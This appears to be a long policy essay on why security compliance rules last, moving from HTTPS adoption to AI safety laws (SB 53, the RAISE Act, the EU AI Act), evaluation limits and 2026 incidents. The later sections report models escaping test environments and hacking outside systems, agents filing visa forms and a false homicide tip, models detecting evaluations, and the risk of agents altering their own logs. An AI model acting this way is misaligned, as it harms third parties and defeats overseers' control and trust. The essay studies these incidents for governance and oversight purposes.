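*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020. In Firefox, the share rose worldwide from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent in some five years, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt. No law required this change. On the table's scale, encrypted browsing would score 2 for tools, at most 1 for enforcement and 6 for outcomes.

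A low price was not enough. Another authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, though it charged to revoke them, and most page loads were still unencrypted four years later. Automation may have mattered more. It also dealt with lapses in maintenance, a problem PCI DSS never solved, because a certificate that renews itself does not depend on an administrator who may be busy or on holiday.

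Evidence suggests that the tools caused some of the growth. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that Let's Encrypt was succeeding in the cheaper part of the web-hosting market during its first year. A $178 certificate would have been the greatest obstacle there.

The other comes from private addresses, such as the one people use to reach their home router. Many networks use the same address, so no authority can establish who owns it and issue a certificate. Among Chrome users on Linux, 84 per cent of page loads used encryption, but the figure rises to nearly 97 per cent excluding private sites. The browser was the same, and encryption lagged where certificates were hard to get. The comparison is imperfect because there is also less reason to encrypt a private site, since an attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit it.

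Let's Encrypt also had help. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) gives the encrypted share at its launch as 39 per cent and writes that Let's Encrypt "can't claim all the credit". *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) describes long-running efforts by engineers and browser makers, including outreach, developer tools and browser changes. Some of the rise in encryption would surely have happened without Let's Encrypt.

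A few companies also accounted for much of the adoption of web encryption. ISRG says the website builders Squarespace and Shopify contributed significantly when its output reached a million certificates a day. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) pointed out that most page visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites supported encryption. Adoption therefore looks more complete when measured by page loads than by websites.

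Progress in HTTPS adoption in Chrome largely stopped after about 2020, and Google then turned to enforcement. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before opening a public site without encryption (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Previously it only displayed "Not Secure", which users could overlook and which appeared after the connection had already exposed their data.

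In 2015 a warning of this kind would have interrupted about half of all pages viewed, and users might have switched browsers. When Google tried it on a small percentage of users in 2025, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic. For many of them, the change was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention", a problem that a deadline can fix.

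So the tools came first, then wide adoption, which made strict enforcement tolerable. Certificate logging followed the same pattern, and most encrypted connections already complied when Chrome's general rule began. This weakens the table's apparent case for enforcement. Penalties that are sure to be applied may have a perfect record partly because nobody dares to impose them until compliance is easy.

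### What RAND and CSET found

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, reviews existing security compliance regimes for lessons on AI. It counts seven regimes but lists eight, covering chemical sites, the electric grid, nuclear plants, health records, payment cards, cloud services and two kinds of government contractor. It identifies four essential elements: leadership with enough capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement.

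Scoring verification and enforcement separately is better than giving both a single score. PCI DSS had fines, but the card networks often could not tell when a business deserved one. RAND cites tests in which some of the scanners used to check merchants did not consistently detect known flaws. Those results are also a reason to doubt the standard's score of 2 for tools.

Enforcement capacity also matters, because a clear owner with too few staff may not be much better than no owner. The American health-privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. The number of government investigators enforcing it fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, or one for every 16,000 or more organisations.

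RAND's four elements don't include tools, although its report contains evidence that they matter. Small medical practices struggled with HIPAA's compulsory risk assessments because they lacked the expertise, and the government responded with templates and interactive software. The report treats this mainly as a question of proportionality and support. The experience of Let's Encrypt suggests that tools deserve more prominence.

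RAND's evidence for enforcement is mixed. Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary grid standards, and in 2005 Congress made penalties possible. But Mitch and colleagues found that regulators generally use penalties sparingly and prefer to agree on a plan for fixing the problem. This is sensible when the alternative is closing a power station, but it also means that few public regulators can enforce a standard the way a browser does when it blocks a page.

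All the regimes had all four elements to some extent, so the review can't show what happens when one is absent. RAND also could not establish which approach produces the best security, because too little data is public. The review does show that a requirement backed by statute can end without being repealed if the law has an expiry date. The rules for chemical sites were based on an act of Congress, and government staff worked with each site on its security plan. When the law expired in 2023, CISA could no longer enforce the rules.

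*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws five lessons from cybersecurity rules in government contracts. The lessons concern matching controls to risk, balancing trust with verification, training procurement staff, supervising outside auditors and requiring incident reports.

Suppliers' own claims to meet a security standard are often unreliable. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 per cent claimed to comply with the Pentagon's security requirements, but only 13 per cent met the minimum, so more than four in five of the claims were wrong. A 2019 audit of nine contractors had already found basic controls missing. The attestations introduced after the SolarWinds attack relied on much the same kind of promise and were probably no more accurate.

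The Pentagon proposed to require audits of most suppliers as a remedy. After industry and other agencies objected, it cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It estimated that an outside assessment would cost about $37,000 a year and a self-assessment about $14,300. Even a self-assessment costs a small supplier far more than a certificate that renews automatically. When people have to do the verification, the expense gives the companies being checked a reason to oppose it.

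Schoemaker thinks outside auditors worked better for cloud services, where they examined one product at a time and the government kept the final decision. But RAND found that the cloud programme was so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. Schoemaker also notes that suppliers had to meet the Pentagon's requirements by 2017, while instruction for the Pentagon's own staff came only in 2020. The tools hypothesis applies to enforcers as well as to the companies they supervise.

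### Weaknesses in the comparison

The scores were assigned in hindsight, and anyone who knows that pinning failed will find it easy to call its tools risky. The tool scores are partly protected from this bias because Laurie warned about lockouts while the standard was still a draft, and the attestation form did not exist when OMB issued its mandate. The enforcement score is more vulnerable, because someone reading OMB's memorandum in 2022 would have learned that agencies had to stop using software without an attestation, and might well have given it a 2 for enforcement.

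Several of the thirteen rows also share a history, so they amount to fewer than thirteen independent cases. Three causes with three possible scores each make 27 combinations, and the table contains nine of them. There is no row in which enforcement was certain but the tools were poor, so the table can't show whether a harsh enough penalty could force people to build the tools themselves. With three hypotheses and five further factors to choose from, at least one was bound to fit thirteen rows fairly well by chance.

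Existing trends may explain some of the adoption. Chip cards were normal in other countries before American shops adopted them, and businesses wanted C2's access controls for their own reasons. The evidence that a deadline caused a change is stronger when the change happens close to the deadline. This was the case with certificate logging, which most certificate authorities waited to adopt until the last month before Chrome's first deadline.

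The table's most serious gap is that it leaves out forgotten standards. DigiNotar alone led to more remedies than the two listed. *Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) studied several others, including one that lets a domain's owner name the authorities allowed to issue its certificates. If many forgotten standards had good tools and disappeared anyway, the apparent advantage of good tools would shrink or vanish. Settling that would require a search through old drafts and expired rules.

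### A rule for forecasting

The rule puts tools first, then the reason to use them. Laplace's rule of succession is a cautious way to turn the counts into a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so if *s* of *n* requirements lasted, the estimated probability that the next one will last is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

1. If the tools are ready, and ignoring the requirement has a nearly certain cost or following it directly benefits whoever does the work, the chance of lasting is about 80 per cent. Logs, chips and port randomisation all lasted, three out of three.
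2. If the tools are ready but the reason to use them is weak, the chance is about 40 per cent. C2 lasted, while PCI DSS and breach notices survived with patchier results.
3. If the tools are not ready, the chance is about 22 per cent. One requirement out of seven lasted, DNSSEC in federal agencies.

These probabilities are starting points, and a forecaster should probably move them towards 50 per cent, because it was easy to draw the groups once the results were known. In 2015 the rule would have given encrypted browsing only a 40 per cent chance, which was too low. It would also have been wrong about federal DNSSEC, where training and weekly scans arrived more than a year after the deadline. A forecast needs revising when a tool or an automatic check appears.

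Each requirement has to be scored on the day it takes effect, because later scores could be chosen to fit the outcome. If requirements in the first group have an 80 per cent chance of lasting, the chance that three or more of the next five fade is about 6 per cent, so that result would be good evidence against the 80 per cent figure.

Europe's SBOM requirement will test the third group. It is due to take effect in December 2027, backed by large fines, but the tools performed poorly in studies from 2023 and 2024. If the tools are still poor when it takes effect, yet by December 2032 three-quarters of manufacturers keep accurate SBOMs and use them to find vulnerable products, then penalties will have worked without ready tools, which the rule implies is unlikely.

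## AI evaluation and documentation rules before the incidents of 2026

AI safety rules rely mainly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. By June 2026, the largest developers evaluated each major model before release and published the results in a "system card". California had made part of this practice mandatory that January. New York and the European Union had also passed laws, but neither could yet fine a developer for breaking them.

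### From tests to a system card

A large AI developer normally has a written safety framework. It lists the model abilities that worry the company, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company promises to add safeguards before releasing any model that reaches a threshold.

Suppose one threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended office network without human help. Testers might begin with 200 short hacking puzzles that a program can mark. If the model solves most of them, they build a practice network, give the model the usual tools and see how far it gets in 50 attempts. They prefer to test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Somebody also has to read the transcripts, since an attempt may have failed only because the model lacked software that a real attacker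 would have installed. Other staff then try to talk the finished version into helping with an attack. Senior managers use the results to decide whether to release the model, and with what protection.

The system card describes these tests, their results, the model's intended uses, and the safeguards the company chose. It can run to more than a hundred pages.

Evaluations sometimes change decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and new filters against weapons questions, because it could no longer rule out from its tests that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic itself had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the result.

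System cards grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every trained model should come with a page or two on what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example card covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and broke down its errors by age and gender. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and described how outside experts had tried to get harmful help from the model.

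No law required any of this, and developers mostly filled in the easy parts. In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers had completed the training section most often, and the limitations and evaluation sections far less often.

The largest AI companies also leave gaps in what they disclose. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 of them on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after their models were released. The index measures whether a company discloses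 something, which is easier to establish than whether the disclosure is true.

### California makes the documents compulsory

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill before signing a narrower one (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The narrower bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

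It covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. That many operations would take 30,000 chips about three months, if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

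Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic report could fit on half a page. It lists the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part, though it may report that none did. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement, so companies that already published good system cards had little to add.

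Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from using a model inside the company. They must review the framework yearly and explain any important change within 30 days. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no specific standard for these disclosures. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

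Unlike the SolarWinds attestations, this arrangement makes a company's promises enforceable, because outsiders can read them and compare them with what the company does. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less, because a broken promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to prove than a broken promise of 50 attempts on a practice network.

### What counts as an incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

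1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

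A model could escape a test environment, break into another company's database and copy records worth $20 million without anyone being hurt. Because the loss is below the $1 billion in the second definition, the developer probably would not have to report the incident unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes. According to Pho, the law did not cover the incidents of July 2026, in which models broke into outside systems.

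Under the first definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft if nobody was physically harmed. The whistleblower section of SB 53 uses a wider definition that includes damage to property.

The reporting thresholds exclude most near misses, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. California's first summary of the reports is due from 1 January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether developers are reporting properly or have had nothing to report.

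### Who would notice a broken promise

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignored its duties would face no fine under it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Visa's fine over the TJX breach was similarly small.

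*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Advocacy groups tend to emphasize the flaws of laws they want to strengthen, but the text of SB 53 supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, and large developers send it a summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. The law does not give the office the power to inspect a company or test a model.

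*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. The law's protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer on the billing system who comes across a hidden test result probably doesn't, and would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

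*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the basic design of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, but that waiting also has dangers. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, so that legislators can write better rules later. In the study's account, government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

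California's oversight so far relies more on trust than on verification. A study published ten months after the state's law took effect still leaves basic choices to California: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Their closeness to the subject is a strength but also a reason to read the study with some care.

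### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Its sponsor wanted to require outside audits, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fines also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

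The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of the definitions in California's SB 53, including the four kinds of incident. It improves on SB 53 by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject and by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office may write further rules on reporting and publication but has no explicit power to test a model. Large developers must register with the office every two years and pay its costs, so it does not depend on the state budget.

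The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act requires providers to evaluate these models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

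A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each advanced model. They also agree to report serious incidents by set deadlines, which range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, is five days, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

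| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | All providers on the EU market; extra duties for the most advanced models |
| Main duties | Framework, transparency report, incident reports | The same, plus registration | Documentation; for advanced models, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports |
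| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; attorney general sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

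The New York date had not changed as of 24 October 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Other parts of the European law have been delayed, and Xinhua reports that the rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Illinois has since enacted a law similar to California's and New York's, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

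Europe has by far the strongest enforcement powers. Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct problems and fine them, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

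Using those powers requires staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. The small number may matter less because few companies build the most advanced models, but each of those companies can assign far more people to a single release. Removing a popular model would also hurt European businesses that use it, and the attestation rule had the same problem.

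### Testing by invitation

The US government pays its own testers to evaluate AI models, which avoids the conflict of interest that card assessors have, but the testing is voluntary for companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before release. In May 2026 the same body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and since renamed CAISSI, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. President Trump halted a planned executive order on AI the same month.

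Tews (2026) argues in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* that industry should lead and standards should follow practice. The paper's example is Anthropic, which changed its rules in May so that partners using its Mythos model to find software flaws could share their findings with regulators and the public. The earlier histories support the second part of this argument, since standards that described existing technology lasted better than those that went beyond it. They give less support to industry leadership, because the card industry's own rules allowed Heartland to leave its internal network unencrypted.

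Private evaluators have a similar problem with access. They usually work under contract to the company whose model they test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), described evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Refusing payment does not entirely solve this. METR, a non-profit evaluator that has relied on donations, has said it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to provide models before release.

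Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that access to private information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. The paper proposes audits of the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

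Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and concede that the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

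Several of their proposals address faults that damaged earlier schemes. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor, as manufacturers did under the Common Criteria. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Audit findings would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed, possibly within days, whereas a payment-card certificate lasts a year. They also call for paying auditors in a way that makes them less dependent on the companies they check, but don't settle on a method.

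Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would presumably get some of this work, which is a reason to question their estimate of the need for audits. But their admission that the higher levels don't yet work goes against their interest. Governments had acted on little of this by June 2026. California passed two laws on evaluators that September.

### Why a test score is harder to trust than a certificate check

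Two careful laboratories can test the same AI model and get different results, whereas two browsers checking the same certificate apply the same mathematics and get the same answer. In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why LLaMA-65B had scored about 64 per cent on one version of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, and 49 per cent on another. Whether the model met a 60 per cent threshold would therefore have depended on the version used. The questions were the same, but one version compared how likely the model was to produce the letters A, B, C and D, while the other compared the likelihood of each full written answer.

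Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 tries, testers who make 100 attempts have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 5,000 attempts is almost certain to see at least one. Better tools or instructions can also raise a model's success rate after release. For both reasons, testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

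Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023. Once most models score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. This is a serious problem for safety thresholds, because a model that passes every available test of a dangerous skill might be just over the threshold or far beyond it. Somebody then has to write a harder test, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old.

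Another problem is that models, unlike certificates, can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 83 per cent, and a group of people scored 92 per cent.

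That result does not show that the models behaved differently when they recognised a test. Needham and colleagues had also asked them directly, which may have prompted their suspicions. But a developer that wants to know whether a model is honest when it isn't being tested needs a test the model can't identify. As models improve, they will probably get better at identifying tests, so honesty tests could become less reliable unless testers improve them at least as quickly.

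These problems affect a duty to test much more than a duty to publish. On the scale used for the thirteen earlier requirements, publishing a system card scored 2 for tools when SB 53 took effect, because the leading developers already did it. It scored 1 for enforcement and 1 for ownership, since several state bodies share the work and each company writes its own framework. Under the forecasting rule, a requirement with these scores has about a 40 per cent chance of lasting. A general duty to test for dangerous abilities would have scored only 1 for tools, which lowers its chance to about 22 per cent, and a larger fine would not raise that figure until the tests improved.

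## The AI incidents of 2026 and the rules they produced

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for dangerous abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also said their models had left test environments that summer and hacked real organisations or websites, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Many of the companies' own researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands more escapes, an estimate so loose that it suggests nobody had been counting.

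### Visa applications and a false police tip

In August the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported that its agents had gone well beyond their task during a hacking evaluation and acted against real people. An agent is an AI system that can take actions by itself, such as sending messages or running programs.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, but two of the names soon became public. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that a model had sent the State Department 20 applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August. *The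 Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

The other organisation was the Philadelphia police. In July, an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent them a tip. It wrote that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They complained of a delay of roughly two months.

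Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and rates them as much less severe than the hacking incidents it reported on 30 July and 9 September. This assessment seems fair for the visa forms. A false tip in a murder case is more worrying, because it could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on somebody.

Nearly all of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew it had anything to report. A deadline that runs from discovery, like the 15 days in California's SB 53, does not shorten that period. It may also give a company a weak reason not to look hard for incidents.

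### Eleven responses and no stated penalty

Some of the official response began before July. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a way to test whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finished the testing framework by its deadline. The tests are voluntary and cover models that are not yet on general release. The break-in at Hugging Face came at a convenient time for this measure but can't have caused it.

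The companies first responded by publishing reports. Some incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, also led to investigations, which *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of 18 September, describes as limited and voluntary. The investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

In September AI chief executives signed an accord with Trump, who has called it "morally binding". The White House took a harder tone on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The leaders of the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said every AI company must immediately disclose incidents involving its models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to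 a company that failed to disclose an incident. The full text also cites no statute and gives no number of days for complying.

In 2021, the Transportation Security Administration could use existing emergency powers to order pipeline operators to report attacks. The task force may have to rely on informal pressure, but it can apply a good deal of it. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which took action against CardSystems after the 2005 card breach, and another is a senior Pentagon official. A company that sells to the government might comply without testing whether the demand is legally enforceable.

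The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for reporting breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The government had told companies six days earlier that reporting was compulsory, before it had chosen anyone to design the system. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

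Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines.

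| Date (2026) | Response | Status | Owner | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Public incident reports | Voluntary | Each company or testing body | None |
| After July | Limited investigations, including of the Hugging Face break-in | Voluntary | No standing body | None |
| August | Federal tests of models' hacking ability | Voluntary | White House | None |
| August | Pause in AISI's highest-risk hacking evaluations | Voluntary | AISI | None |
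| September | White House accord with AI chief executives | "Morally binding" | Working group of the task force | None reported |
| September | Promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators | Voluntary | Each company | None |
| 9 October | Suspension of live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | Voluntary | Anthropic | None |
| 9 October | Demand for immediate disclosure | Called compulsory | Super Intelligence Force | None stated |
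| 16 October | Ten key practices on incidents | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | None |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Voluntary | Signatories | None |
| 13 November | Minimum standards for evaluators | Proposal | Epoch AI | None |

The state and European laws already in force still carry fines, and California passed two laws on evaluators in September. A national duty with a penalty would probably require an act of Congress. In early December, Leiserson called on Congress to lead, in testimony to two House subcommittees on cyber incidents involving AI (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026).

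The responses that most clearly changed systems or decisions were the ones organisations imposed on themselves. Anthropic gave up live internet access in its internal evaluations, which makes some tests less realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest work until it had tightened its controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. An organisation whose agent hacks a third party has to apologise and pay for the investigation, so it has some reason to prevent a repeat even if no regulator is watching. In that respect the changes resemble the 2008 patch for the domain name system, which operators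 installed to protect their own customers.

These precautions may not last as well as the patch did. An operator had no reason to remove the patch, whereas every week of caution delays a company that is racing to release models. AISI resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October and published an account of what it had changed before resuming, but a company could relax its precautions without telling anyone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that Anthropic had revised its evaluation process, and outsiders will largely have to take the company's word for how well the new process works.

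### What counts as a control incident

The most detailed government document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NSA is the National Security Agency, which once evaluated computers against the Orange Book. The Trump administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the document's main term is "SI control incident". Such an incident has three elements:

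1. An agent takes a significant action.
2. Neither its operator nor an attacker instructed it to.
3. The action compromises a limit that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or to keep humans in charge.

A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise complaints stored in a test copy of its customer database, but the agent opens the live database and changes some records. That is a control incident, even if no customer notices. If an engineer happens to stop the agent just before it opens the live database, that is a near miss. But if one of the complaints contains an attacker's hidden instruction to open the live database, the agencies would not treat the result mainly as a control incident, because somebody told the agent to do it.

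A cybersecurity incident is usually defined by the system or information attacked, while a control incident is defined by the AI system that misbehaves. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like both. The visa applications were probably only a control incident, since the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems.

This definition is far better for learning from incidents than the ones in SB 53, most of which require a death or an injury. Its weak point is the word "significant". Companies are to set their own criteria and severity scores, and the agencies leave severity scores for future work. One developer might record the altered database as a serious incident while another records it as a near miss or doesn't record it. The Orange Book's evaluators argued for years over similar wording.

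One of the agencies, NSA, has already described the term differently. Its announcement of 20 October refers to significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). Under the document itself, an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside, and the reference point is the operator's limits, not the user's intent. A company could therefore quote the announcement to justify leaving the altered database out of its figures. NSA also encourages all organisations that use the technology to adopt the practices, but most businesses that use an AI assistant could not carry out half of them. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

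### Evidence, root causes and whom to tell

The ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company should collect, keep and analyse evidence. In Hoefer's description, staff use tamper-resistant logs to reconstruct what the agents did. They look for the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen the controls before letting the agents resume.

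Without such logs, an agent with broad access to the computer it runs on might be able to alter the record of its own actions, as the intruder at DigiNotar could.

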